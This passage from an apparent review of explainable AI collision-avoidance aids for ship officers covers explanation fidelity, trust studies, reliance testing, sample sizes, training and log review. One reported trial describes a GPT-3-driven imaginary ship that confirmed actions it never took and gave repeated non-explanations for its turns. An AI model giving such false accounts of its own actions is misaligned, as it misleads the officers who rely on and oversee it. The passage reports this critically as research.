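Yoshioka and Hashimoto also tried a second measure, based on how much the chosen rudder angle improved each of the critic's values compared with steering straight ahead. In one encounter, both measures rose at about 600 seconds but trended differently between 200 and 500 seconds. The explanation an officer saw for the same manoeuvre could therefore have depended on which measure the maker displayed. The researchers say they need experts to help evaluate the two methods further.

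Even an accurate display of this kind shows the officer only which ship mattered, not whether the target is red because of its distance, speed or expected path. The display could still be useful in heavy traffic, where three of the seven students in Madsen and colleagues' pilot wanted to see which ships the system had taken into account.

#### No test with officers

The researchers tested the model only in simulated encounters, without officers, and measured neither trust nor human error. Yet the title of Osaka Metropolitan University's press release about the work, *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025), presents both effects as established. Hashimoto is more cautious in the release, saying, "I think we can earn the trust of maritime workers."

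Ranjan and Kulkarni (2025) reviewed studies of autonomous road vehicles and found that explanations significantly improved people's understanding in all cases. The effect on trust was generally positive, but not always statistically significant.

### Importance scores

An importance score shows how much an input influenced the result. One way to calculate it is to change or remove the input and see how much the result changes. Yoshioka and Hashimoto consider such methods too slow for real-time use because the software has to recalculate the result for many different changes to the input.

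Importance scores can also be correct but uninformative. In the crossing example, the risk score of 0.66 is the square root of a grade for distance multiplied by a grade for time. Replacing either the distance or the time with a harmless value reduces the score to zero. Each input therefore seems to account for the whole score, and a method that shares the credit fairly would give "distance 50%, time 50%". It would give the same answer for every ship with a score above zero, so the officer would learn nothing about this particular ship.

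#### The Antwerp survey

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, the survey with 66 completed responses, showed respondents importance scores for speed and rudder. The researchers prepared the images to match the correct decision, without using a working AI system, so the survey tested people's reactions to this type of display and not the fidelity of an actual explanation.

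In *From Sea to System* (Jirak, Maes and colleagues, 2025), respondents imagined being the master of a ship whose officer of the watch had called them late to a close encounter. They saw four images of a simple situation, then four of a busier one with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. The assistant's output gave its decision and the feature that had most influenced that decision.

On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the typical answers were:

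| Statement | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Negative statements about the assistant, such as that it was deceptive | 2 |
| Positive statements about trusting it | 3 |
| "After seeing the assistant, I changed what I intended to do" | 2 |

Respondents neither distrusted the assistant nor strongly trusted it. Their trust was about the same in the busy situation as in the simple one, though they were slightly more inclined to change their plans in the busy one. The survey found no clear difference in trust by age or experience at sea.

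Respondents worried about faulty sensors and jamming. Some also doubted that an assistant could handle a sequence of connected encounters, and others expected more distraction and alarms. One feared that "junior officers no longer learn to judge traffic situations by their own". An explanation might help a junior officer learn if it named the ship and the rule involved, but an importance score for the rudder identifies neither.

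The survey cannot show whether the importance scores affected trust. No group saw the assistant's decisions without the scores, and respondents rated their trust only after seeing both together. The questions about explanations also measured several things, so a single average for "explanation quality" would mean little.

### A sentence beside the highlighted ship

Patton and colleagues did include a group without explanations. They recruited 128 people online and excluded two for inattention. Participants moved a ship step by step among six others and had to work out which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted them by moving closer or shadowed them by copying their movements.

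After five moves, the aid highlighted the most suspicious ship in yellow. Half the participants also saw a sentence giving the reason, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves.

| | With the reason | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid, out of 7 | 5.49 | 5.03 |
| Followed the aid, all trials | 88% | 86% |
| Followed the aid when it was wrong | 74% | 68% |
| Moves before deciding | 16.5 | 15.1 |

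The sentence made participants trust the aid more, and this was the only statistically significant difference. Participants using the aid were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the aid alone, and the sentence did not significantly improve their accuracy or make them better at noticing the aid's mistakes. On a ship, the added trust could encourage overreliance.

Participants seemed to read the sentence, at least at first. They spent 2.3 seconds on the move when it appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before. But they may have learned little from it that they could not see for themselves. When they picked the right ship, they also identified its behaviour correctly about 93 percent of the time, with or without the sentence. They also had to remember many earlier moves, which may have left little attention for reading.

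The sentence had high fidelity, because the aid did rank ships by counting such moves, but it did not compare the highlighted ship with the others. A count of 13 out of 15 is strong evidence if the next-highest count is 5, but weak evidence if it is 12. Adding the second-highest count might have helped participants recognise a doubtful highlight, although the experiment did not test this.

An officer's radar already shows the CPA, so repeating it as the reason for a flag may add little. A reason is more likely to help when it includes something the officer cannot easily see, such as a predicted turn or an estimated length.

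The position of the reason on the display also matters. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five participants used a system that described hazards in camera images. The warning and AI-written text were on one screen and the map was on another. All five dealt with the hazard safely and found the system more useful than no guidance, but those who concentrated on the camera view often missed details on the map, and those who relied on the map paid less attention to the scene. Participants asked for the ship's course and track on the camera view. Putting a short reason next to the ship's symbol would avoid some switching between screens.

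### Systems that officers can question

Officers can ask a conversational system their own questions, whereas a prepared sentence answers only the question its designer expected. Hodne and Skåden (2022) tested this in *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces* with seven ship officers and two operators from vessel traffic services, which monitor shipping from ashore.

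The participants exchanged messages with an imaginary autonomous ship called Automat Express. The ship officers' case involved a possible collision in poor visibility. GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the ship's replies based on a short description of the ship and its plans, along with some sample answers. The model was not connected to any navigation system.

Some conversations went well. One officer asked the ship to increase the CPA or pass astern, received a clear reply and felt that he understood the situation. Eight of the nine participants said they had gained a sense of what was going on. But several replies were misleading or dangerous:

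| What the officer did | What the reply was | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the ship to change radio channel | Agreement | Nothing changed, though the officer thought it might have |
| Asked repeatedly why it had changed course | The same statement about avoiding a collision | It did not explain why the ship had turned towards him in the first place |
| Asked for a CPA of 0.3 miles, which the speech software heard as 70.3 | Agreement to 70.3 miles | The distance was absurd |
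| Told it to steer 280° at full speed | Agreement | The officer realised he had told it to ram him |

The officer who kept asking why eventually worked out the answer himself after learning that the ship was bound for Rotterdam, but he said it had taken too long.

Almost all participants were concerned about the lack of assurance behind the replies. Several said they would keep watching the ship to see whether its actions matched the replies, and many wanted to speak to a human operator.

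The main problem is that the replies did not come from the system that would steer the ship. A current language model would probably repeat itself less and identify 70.3 miles as nonsensical, but better writing would not solve this problem, and more fluent replies could make a false reason harder to detect.

A safer design would use the language model only for the wording. If the officer asked "Why not turn to port?", the planner would calculate the costs of that turn, and the language model would put the comparison into a sentence. If the planner had no relevant value, the answer would be "not calculated". This would combine conversation with the contrastive method and let officers choose which alternative to compare, as three of the four officers in that trial had wanted.

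It would also allow for differences between officers. One participant in the contrastive trial saw no need for alternatives that reduced speed, because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other. But four of the seven ship officers who talked to Automat Express said they would have slowed down.

Typing is awkward during a watch, and the speech software often misheard the officers. Hodne and Skåden suggest buttons for common questions, which would be quicker and less prone to error. In *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, Hodne, Skåden and colleagues develop the idea as a way for other ships and shore stations to question an autonomous vessel. An officer questioning an aid on the same bridge needs a simpler tool, because most questions will concern one flag and a few possible turns.

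### Checking that the reason is true

A maker can test fidelity without officers by replaying logged flags:

1. Take a flag and the cause shown on the screen.
2. Change only that cause to a harmless value and run the software again.
3. Check whether the flag disappears.
4. Restore the original value, change something the explanation did not mention, and check that the flag stays.

Suppose the screen gives a small CPA as the cause of the flag in the crossing example. After six minutes, the risk score is 0.86, above the flag limit of 0.7. If the maker raises the CPA to 2 miles and changes nothing else, the score falls to zero and the flag disappears, so the CPA was a real cause. If the screen had named the type of vessel instead, and changing it made no difference to the score, the explanation would have been wrong.

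If the flag stayed in 30 of 200 such tests, the maker would need to examine those 30 cases. The explanation may be false in some of them. In others, the ship may have had two causes that were each enough to raise the flag, and the display should then name both.

The same method can produce a useful explanation. After six minutes, the display could show that the target would lose its flag if its CPA were above about 1.0 mile. When the flag first appears, though, that threshold is only 0.53 miles, because the score has just reached the limit. An officer could mistake 0.53 miles for a safe distance, so the display should not present it as one.

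### A model flag for the crossing example

The score passes 0.7 about a minute after the start, when the target is 5.7 miles away. The flag could contain the following:

| Part | What the officer sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "CPA 0.5 miles. You cross ahead" | At once |
| Time left | "20 min to CPA" | At once |
| Doubt | A band from 0.3 to 0.8 miles on the chart, marked "if neither ship alters" | At once |
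| Rule | "If in sight: crossing, you give way (Rule 15)" | On request |
| Data | "Radar 3 s, AIS 8 s, in agreement. Camera not used" | On request, unless there is a fault |
| Effect of waiting | "30° to starboard: 1.0 mile now, 0.6 in 5 min" | On request |

The cause does not mention the score. It gives the distance in miles and adds that own ship will cross ahead.

The rule begins with "if in sight" because Rule 15 applies only when the ships can see each other. One of the officers who questioned Automat Express argued that poor visibility brought the encounter under Rule 19 and that he would not have the right of way. The software may not have information about what the officer can see from the window.

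In a routine encounter, the three items shown first are probably enough. The others can come later, because showing the reasoning slowed the navigators in van de Merwe and colleagues' experiment.

The aid should give a fuller reason without being asked when its advice is likely to surprise the officer. If it suggests turning 30° to port, for example, the screen should immediately show that this gives a CPA of about 2 miles, compared with 1 mile for a turn to starboard, but takes own ship ahead of the target, which Rule 15 discourages. The officer could then reject the advice for a good reason instead of guessing why the aid gave it.

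The aid should also give the reason when a flag depends on something the officer cannot see on the radar. If a ferry's closest point of approach is 3 miles but the software predicts that it will turn towards own ship, the aid should show "expected turn" with the flag. If the danger appears late, the aid should show only the cause, the time left and any data fault.

An officer also needs a reason when a flag disappears. Suppose the target slows to 9 knots after six minutes. The CPA rises to 1.1 miles, the score drops to 0.63 and the flag disappears. The display should briefly show "Flag removed: target slowed to 9 knots by radar, CPA 1.1 miles". Naming the sensor matters because a false AIS speed could also remove the flag while the ship was still approaching at 12 knots.

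## Testing the system with officers and training them to use it

Only a trial can show whether the model flag in the crossing example helps officers decide when to follow the aid, even if the flag looks clear to its designer. The trial has to include cases where the aid gives wrong advice, because when the aid is right, an officer who follows it blindly gets the same results as one who checks it carefully.

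### A test of reliance

A maker or shipowner could run the test in a bridge simulator:

1. Ask several experienced navigators to agree which actions would be acceptable in each encounter, without showing them the aid's advice.
2. Assign officers at random to two groups. Both groups get the same advice in the same encounters, but only one sees the explanations.
3. Present each encounter on the ordinary instruments and record what the officer decides to do.
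4. Switch on the aid and let the officer keep or change that decision.
5. Make the aid wrong in some encounters, without telling the officers which.
6. Count how often each group follows right advice and how often it follows wrong advice. Also record the time taken and every check, such as a compass bearing.

If the aid only scores the traffic, following wrong advice includes doing nothing about a dangerous ship because its score is low.

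Asking for a decision before showing the advice is now common practice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used this sequence. It helps because an officer whose final decision matches the advice may have reached it independently. The most informative cases are those in which the officer and the aid disagree at first:

| Officer's first decision | Aid's advice | Officer's final decision | Result |
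|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Good use of the aid |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Dismissal |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Good independent judgement |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

The sequence can also make officers look more independent than they would be at sea. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34 percent of the time, and those who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own correct decision 80 percent of the time. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, whereas an officer on watch may see the score before forming a view. The test should therefore include some encounters in which the aid is on from the start.

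#### Choosing realistic errors

During testing, the aid should fail in ways the real software could, and the officer should have some way to notice, because otherwise the result would depend on luck.

| How the aid is wrong | What the officer sees | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| It uses a false AIS speed | A low score and no flag | Radar CPA, compass bearing |
| It misses an unlit boat | Nothing | View from the window |
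| It takes a fishing vessel for an ordinary power-driven ship | Advice to hold course | The vessel's lights or shapes |
| It ignores a third ship when suggesting a turn | A turn that looks safe for one target | Radar, trial manoeuvre |

Some of the correct advice should look surprising, such as a justified turn to port. Otherwise, officers can do well by rejecting anything unusual. The explanations also have to come from the actual software, because researchers who write clearer ones by hand are testing a better product than the one officers will use.

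The number of errors the system makes in a test is a compromise. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a medical experiment, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. The researchers wanted enough errors to measure overreliance, but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system. Pharmer and colleagues had a similar aim when they made their aid right 87.5 percent of the time, a rate they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

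### Why both counts matter

Suppose the aid's advice is right 75 percent of the time, and officers follow 75 percent of the right advice and 57 percent of the wrong advice, roughly as the students did in the second Caskade experiment. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to a correct decision, the share of correct decisions is:

(0.75 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.43) = 0.5625 + 0.1075 = 0.67

For 100 decisions, rounded to whole numbers, this gives:

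| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 56 | 19 | 75 |
| Wrong advice | 14 | 11 | 25 |

The officers decide correctly 67 percent of the time, but would reach 75 percent by always following the aid. They catch 11 of its errors but add 19 of their own. If an explanation cut the share of wrong advice they follow to 40 percent and changed nothing else, they would be correct 71 percent of the time, still below the aid's 75 percent.

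This does not mean officers should follow the aid blindly. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but following wrong advice could cause a collision, while rejecting right advice may only mean taking a different safe turn. The calculation also assumes only two choices, but an officer who rejects a wrong turn may choose another bad one, as some of the Caskade students seem to have done. The test should therefore report the two counts separately, along with how close the ships came.

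A single accuracy figure can hide an increase in overreliance. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw one verdict based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications, each with an explanation.

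| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 68% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 65% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 67% |

People with the fuller display made more correct decisions mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was mostly correct. They were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They also tended to treat agreement between the two separate verdicts as proof that the AI was right, although the researchers had made it equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. An officer could easily make the same mistake on reading "radar and AIS agree".

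### What trust questionnaires miss

A questionnaire asks for a general opinion of the aid, but calibrated reliance depends on what an officer does in each encounter. Imagine two officers using an aid that is right 75 percent of the time:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 75% | 90% |
| Follows wrong advice | 57% | 12% |
| Follows advice overall | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Decides correctly | 67% | 89.5% |

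Both officers could truthfully report that they usually follow the aid, and both might give it the same trust rating, even though officer B is much better at recognising its errors. Raees and Papangelis similarly point out that people can express high trust in a system that happens to agree with them, so high trust does not show whether they rely on it appropriately.

The Antwerp survey, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, asked respondents whether they would override the assistant if they disagreed with it. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and the survey could not check those predictions against how they handled errors, because the assistant never made any.

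Questionnaires can still help explain why officers followed or rejected advice. An officer who ignored a correct flag might report that the label was too small or that the suggested turn looked illegal, and the maker would need to fix each problem differently.

### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose a maker hopes that explanations will reduce the following of wrong advice from 57 to 40 percent. The usual standard is a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of wrong-advice decisions needed in each group is then:

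(1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.57 × 0.43) + (0.40 × 0.60)] ÷ (0.57 − 0.40)² ≈ 132

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided significance level of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, each group needs 528 encounters to produce 132 decisions where the advice is wrong.

This assumes that every decision is independent, but an officer who follows one piece of wrong advice is probably more likely to follow the next. If each officer supplies m decisions, and the correlation between decisions by the same officer is r, the total has to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With an invented correlation of 0.2, the numbers are:

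| Wrong-advice encounters per officer | Decisions needed per group | Officers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 132 |
| 4 | 212 | 53 |
| 8 | 317 | 40 |

Doubling the encounters per officer from four to eight reduces the number of officers needed by only about a quarter. The correlation between the same officer's responses could be lower. Mishra and colleagues found that accuracy varied between participants hardly more than chance would produce. But the deck officers in the simulated Norwegian fjord differed widely in how readily they took over, so a maker should not assume that the correlation is zero.

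Few shipowners could recruit 80 to 100 officers. Makers could pool trials across several owners. They could also have each officer use both versions of the display in different encounters, which usually reduces the number of officers needed. A small trial can still find serious faults. If 9 of 12 officers overlook the same data warning, the maker has good reason to redesign the warning before testing further. But such a trial cannot show that an aid is safe. Even if none of the 12 officers followed a piece of wrong advice, the true share of officers who would follow it could plausibly be as high as 22 percent.

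### What makes trials misleading

Aids fail far more often in trials than they should at sea. If one recommendation in four is wrong in a trial, an officer has a 76 percent chance of seeing at least one error in the first five encounters, and may become suspicious. At sea, the same officer might use the aid for months before it fails badly. Trials therefore probably understate overreliance and may overstate dismissal.

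A maker can partly correct for this by giving officers a long run of accurate advice before the first error. But only that first error shows how an officer responds to a surprise, so each officer provides just one useful decision, and the maker needs 132 officers per group instead of 53.

Low stakes can have the opposite effect by making people less careful. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with the help of an imperfect aid. The researchers varied how much money depended on each decision. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but doing so carried a penalty.

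When more money was at stake, participants checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice, but they also reported a higher workload. A trial with nothing at stake may therefore exaggerate overreliance. However, a small payment cannot reproduce responsibility for a ship, and an officer who fears the consequences may follow the aid to have a defence if something goes wrong.

Greater transparency made participants check less, without making their decisions more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time. That may be reasonable when checking takes a lot of time or effort and the advice is usually good. On a bridge, though, the check may be a compass bearing or a look out of the window, which the officer also needs for other reasons. If a maker finds that explanations speed up decisions, it should examine which checks officers have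 dropped.

Novelty can distort test results. Officers may pay a new aid unusual attention, or dismiss it because the controls are unfamiliar. Short sessions also give them little time to become complacent or to learn how the aid typically behaves. A follow-up test after several months of use would help, with new encounters so that officers cannot answer from memory.

Students can help a maker find confusing labels at low cost, but the final test needs people who already know how to judge an encounter. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real system.

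### The Newcastle experiment with 60 seafarers

Researchers at Newcastle University tested whether brief training could help officers notice a failure. In *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), 30 qualified officers and 30 cadets with at least 12 months at sea each watched one of two five-minute videos. The behavioural video explained situation awareness, automation bias and complacency, and how to counter the last two. The technical video covered the autopilot, ECDIS and radar, and how autonomous ships might use them.

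Each participant then stood a 30-minute simulated watch on a ship steering due west on autopilot, with paperwork to complete and alarms sounding every five minutes. After 12.5 minutes, the gyrocompass began to drift and the ship turned to port by 1° a minute. The main heading display still showed 270°. A second gyrocompass showed the true heading, and an alarm sounded 12.5 minutes into the fault because the ship had left its track.

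Only 18 of the 60 participants noticed the fault, nine of them after the alarm. The other 70 percent missed it, the same share that never reacted to the faster compass drift in Chan, Pazouki and Norman's earlier experiment.

| Participants who noticed | Behavioural video | Technical video |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified officers | 10 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Cadets | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All | 15 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

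The researchers reported the totals, but the split by rank is a reconstruction. The published percentages for participants who reacted before the alarm are impossible with these totals unless the labels of two groups were swapped. If the labels are switched back, the percentages fit the numbers in the table.

Experience appears to have helped, since 13 qualified officers noticed the fault and only 5 cadets did. The researchers conclude that training mattered more than rank, partly because cadets who saw the behavioural video and officers who saw the technical one did not differ significantly. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between them, but the gap between the two videos, 15 against 3, is too large to put down to chance.

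Noticing the fault was easier than finding its cause. All 18 called the captain, but only eight switched the autopilot to the working gyrocompass, and only three completed the steps the researchers required for a correct diagnosis. An officer who notices a fault in a risk score may be unable to tell whether it comes from the AIS data, the ship's own heading or the software. Training therefore has to cover what to do after noticing a fault, such as setting the score aside and relying on compass and radar.

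The questionnaires would have been a poor substitute for the simulator. Participants who missed the fault scored slightly better on questions about situation awareness, though the difference could be due to chance. Those who noticed it expressed less trust in automated systems they had trained with, but were more likely to say they would trust the automation when they were tired. The researchers suspect the wording confused people.

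The results may overstate what five minutes of training can achieve. Participants watched the video immediately before the exercise, so half of them had just heard a warning about trusting automation too much. The researchers recommend testing again after an hour, a day or a week. The experiment also had no comparison group that went without a video. Because every watch contained a fault, it could not show whether the behavioural video also made people distrust working equipment, which would lead officers to dismiss risk scores more often.

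In the doctoral thesis that includes both simulator experiments, *Transition towards autonomous shipping*, Chan (2024) recommends adding behavioural training to officers' courses. The evidence supports trying it, with refresher exercises and a check on whether officers suspect faults that aren't there as well as whether they miss real ones.

### From training to standing orders

How a shipowner introduces and manages an aid can matter as much as the display. In 2026, the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, published *The evidence, the gaps and the way forward*, the first report of a project on how technology affects seafarers. The project reviewed 471 maritime casualties from 2005 to 2025. Technology directly caused 35 of them, according to the institute's press release, *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (The Maritime Executive, 2026). Safety management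 had failed in 89 percent of those 35 cases, and resources had been inadequate in 77 percent.

Technology-related casualties more often involved people misusing, misunderstanding or ignoring a system than broken hardware. The institute also found that seafarers complain about excessive alarms, inconsistent controls and poor familiarisation, but do not generally resist new technology. It recommends realistic training that is specific to the ship.

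These figures cover technology in general, not AI risk scores. Investigators may find safety management failures in most accidents, whatever the cause, so we can't conclude from the 89 percent that better management would have prevented those casualties. But the findings are consistent with those from the Royal Majesty investigation.

Standing orders are the master's written instructions to the officers of the watch. For a ship with a risk display, they could include the following:

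- Judge the encounter by eye, compass and radar before looking at the score, if there is time.
- Never hold course only because a score is low or a ship has no flag.
- If the aid disagrees with another source about a ship that may pass close, assume there is a risk of collision and call the master.
- Do not set an alarm limit to zero to stop unwanted alarms. Tell the master, who can approve another setting.
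- Tell the relieving officer about any changed limits, muted alerts or excluded sensors.

The master is more useful as a second judge if the officer describes the traffic before mentioning the score. Berger and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by combining existing decisions. When a person and an AI disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. In all ten data sets, this was more accurate than giving one person AI advice, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points.

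The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person sided with the first only 47 percent of the time. On a ship, a second opinion should therefore never overrule the cautious choice. An officer who sees danger should slow down or turn in ample time, even if the master thinks the ship will pass clear and the aid predicts the same.

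### Drills in which the aid is wrong

Officers need to learn when to doubt the explanation as well as where to find it. In an opinion piece, *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill* (2026), Gleb Tsipursky proposes an exercise in which the aid gives a reassuring summary and the instructor then supplies a conflicting observation from another source. The trainee has to explain the discrepancy before deciding what to trust. Tsipursky suggests that the instructor check whether the trainee can restate the summary's claim, identify the observations that would confirm or contradict it, name what is still unknown, and explain when to call the master. He offers no evidence that the drill works, but the Newcastle results suggest that this kind of training is worth testing.

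The crossing example with the false AIS speed would make a good drill. After six minutes the aid gives a score of 0.52, shows a CPA of 1.36 miles and raises no flag. The instructor then reports that the compass bearing has changed by only two degrees. A good answer would be that the score is based on a speed of 9 knots, that this speed can be checked by radar, and that own ship should prepare to give way in the meantime.

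Other drills should have the aid correctly flag a danger that the officer has missed, because officers will learn to dismiss an aid that is wrong in every drill. Instructors should run both kinds of drill in a simulator or with recorded encounters, because false data on a working bridge could cause an accident.

### Practice without the aid

Officers also need to keep judging encounters for themselves. A shipowner could require regular practice without scores, like the manual steering practice on one of the Norwegian ferries.

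In clear weather and light traffic, the officer could hide the scores, write down which ships need attention and what action to take, and then reveal the scores. The ordinary radar alarms would stay on. The exercise takes a few minutes and, like the reliance test, records what the officer decides before seeing the advice. If an officer increasingly misses ships that the aid has flagged correctly, the master can arrange more practice before the skill declines further.

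### Reading the logs

After installation, the system should record each flag or suggestion, the data and explanation on the screen, and what the officer did. It should also record muted alerts, changed limits and periods when the display was off. The International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations reports in its newsletter that it is working on the frequency of alerts on ships with integrated bridge systems (IFSMA, 2026). With good logs, an owner could find out which alerts the crew keeps silencing without waiting for that work.

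The logs can give early signs of both errors, though each sign may have an innocent explanation:

| Sign in the logs | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officers accept suggestions within a second or two | Overreliance | They had already planned the same turn |
| Officers rarely act on a ship until the aid flags it | Overreliance | The aid flags ships very early |
| Overrides almost stop, but the aid's error rate has not fallen | Overreliance | The remaining errors are minor |
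| Officers mute most alerts at once | Dismissal | They are already dealing with the cause |
| Someone sets a limit to zero or switches off the display | Dismissal | The aid does not suit those waters |
| Officers reject one type of suggestion much more than others | Dismissal | That type of suggestion is often wrong |

The override rate alone can be misleading, even when it is close to the aid's error rate. Suppose the aid makes 300 suggestions in a month and officers override 12 of them, or 4 percent. An experienced navigator reviews all 300 and finds that 15, or 5 percent, were wrong. If only 3 of the 12 overrides were of wrong suggestions, the officers followed 12 of the 15 wrong suggestions, or 80 percent, and rejected 9 that were right.

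The reviewer should judge each encounter before seeing what the aid suggested or what the officer did. The review also has to include some encounters that the aid didn't flag, because the log of flags leaves out any danger the aid missed. Radar recordings and near-miss reports can help find these missed dangers.

Officers will probably stop overriding the aid, or stop reporting its faults, if the company uses the logs to punish them. The owner should agree with the crew beforehand who can see the logs and for what purpose. The maker also needs the results, since the software may have a fault if good officers keep rejecting the same suggestion. After each software update, the maker should replay the encounters from the original test and tell officers which scores or suggestions have changed.
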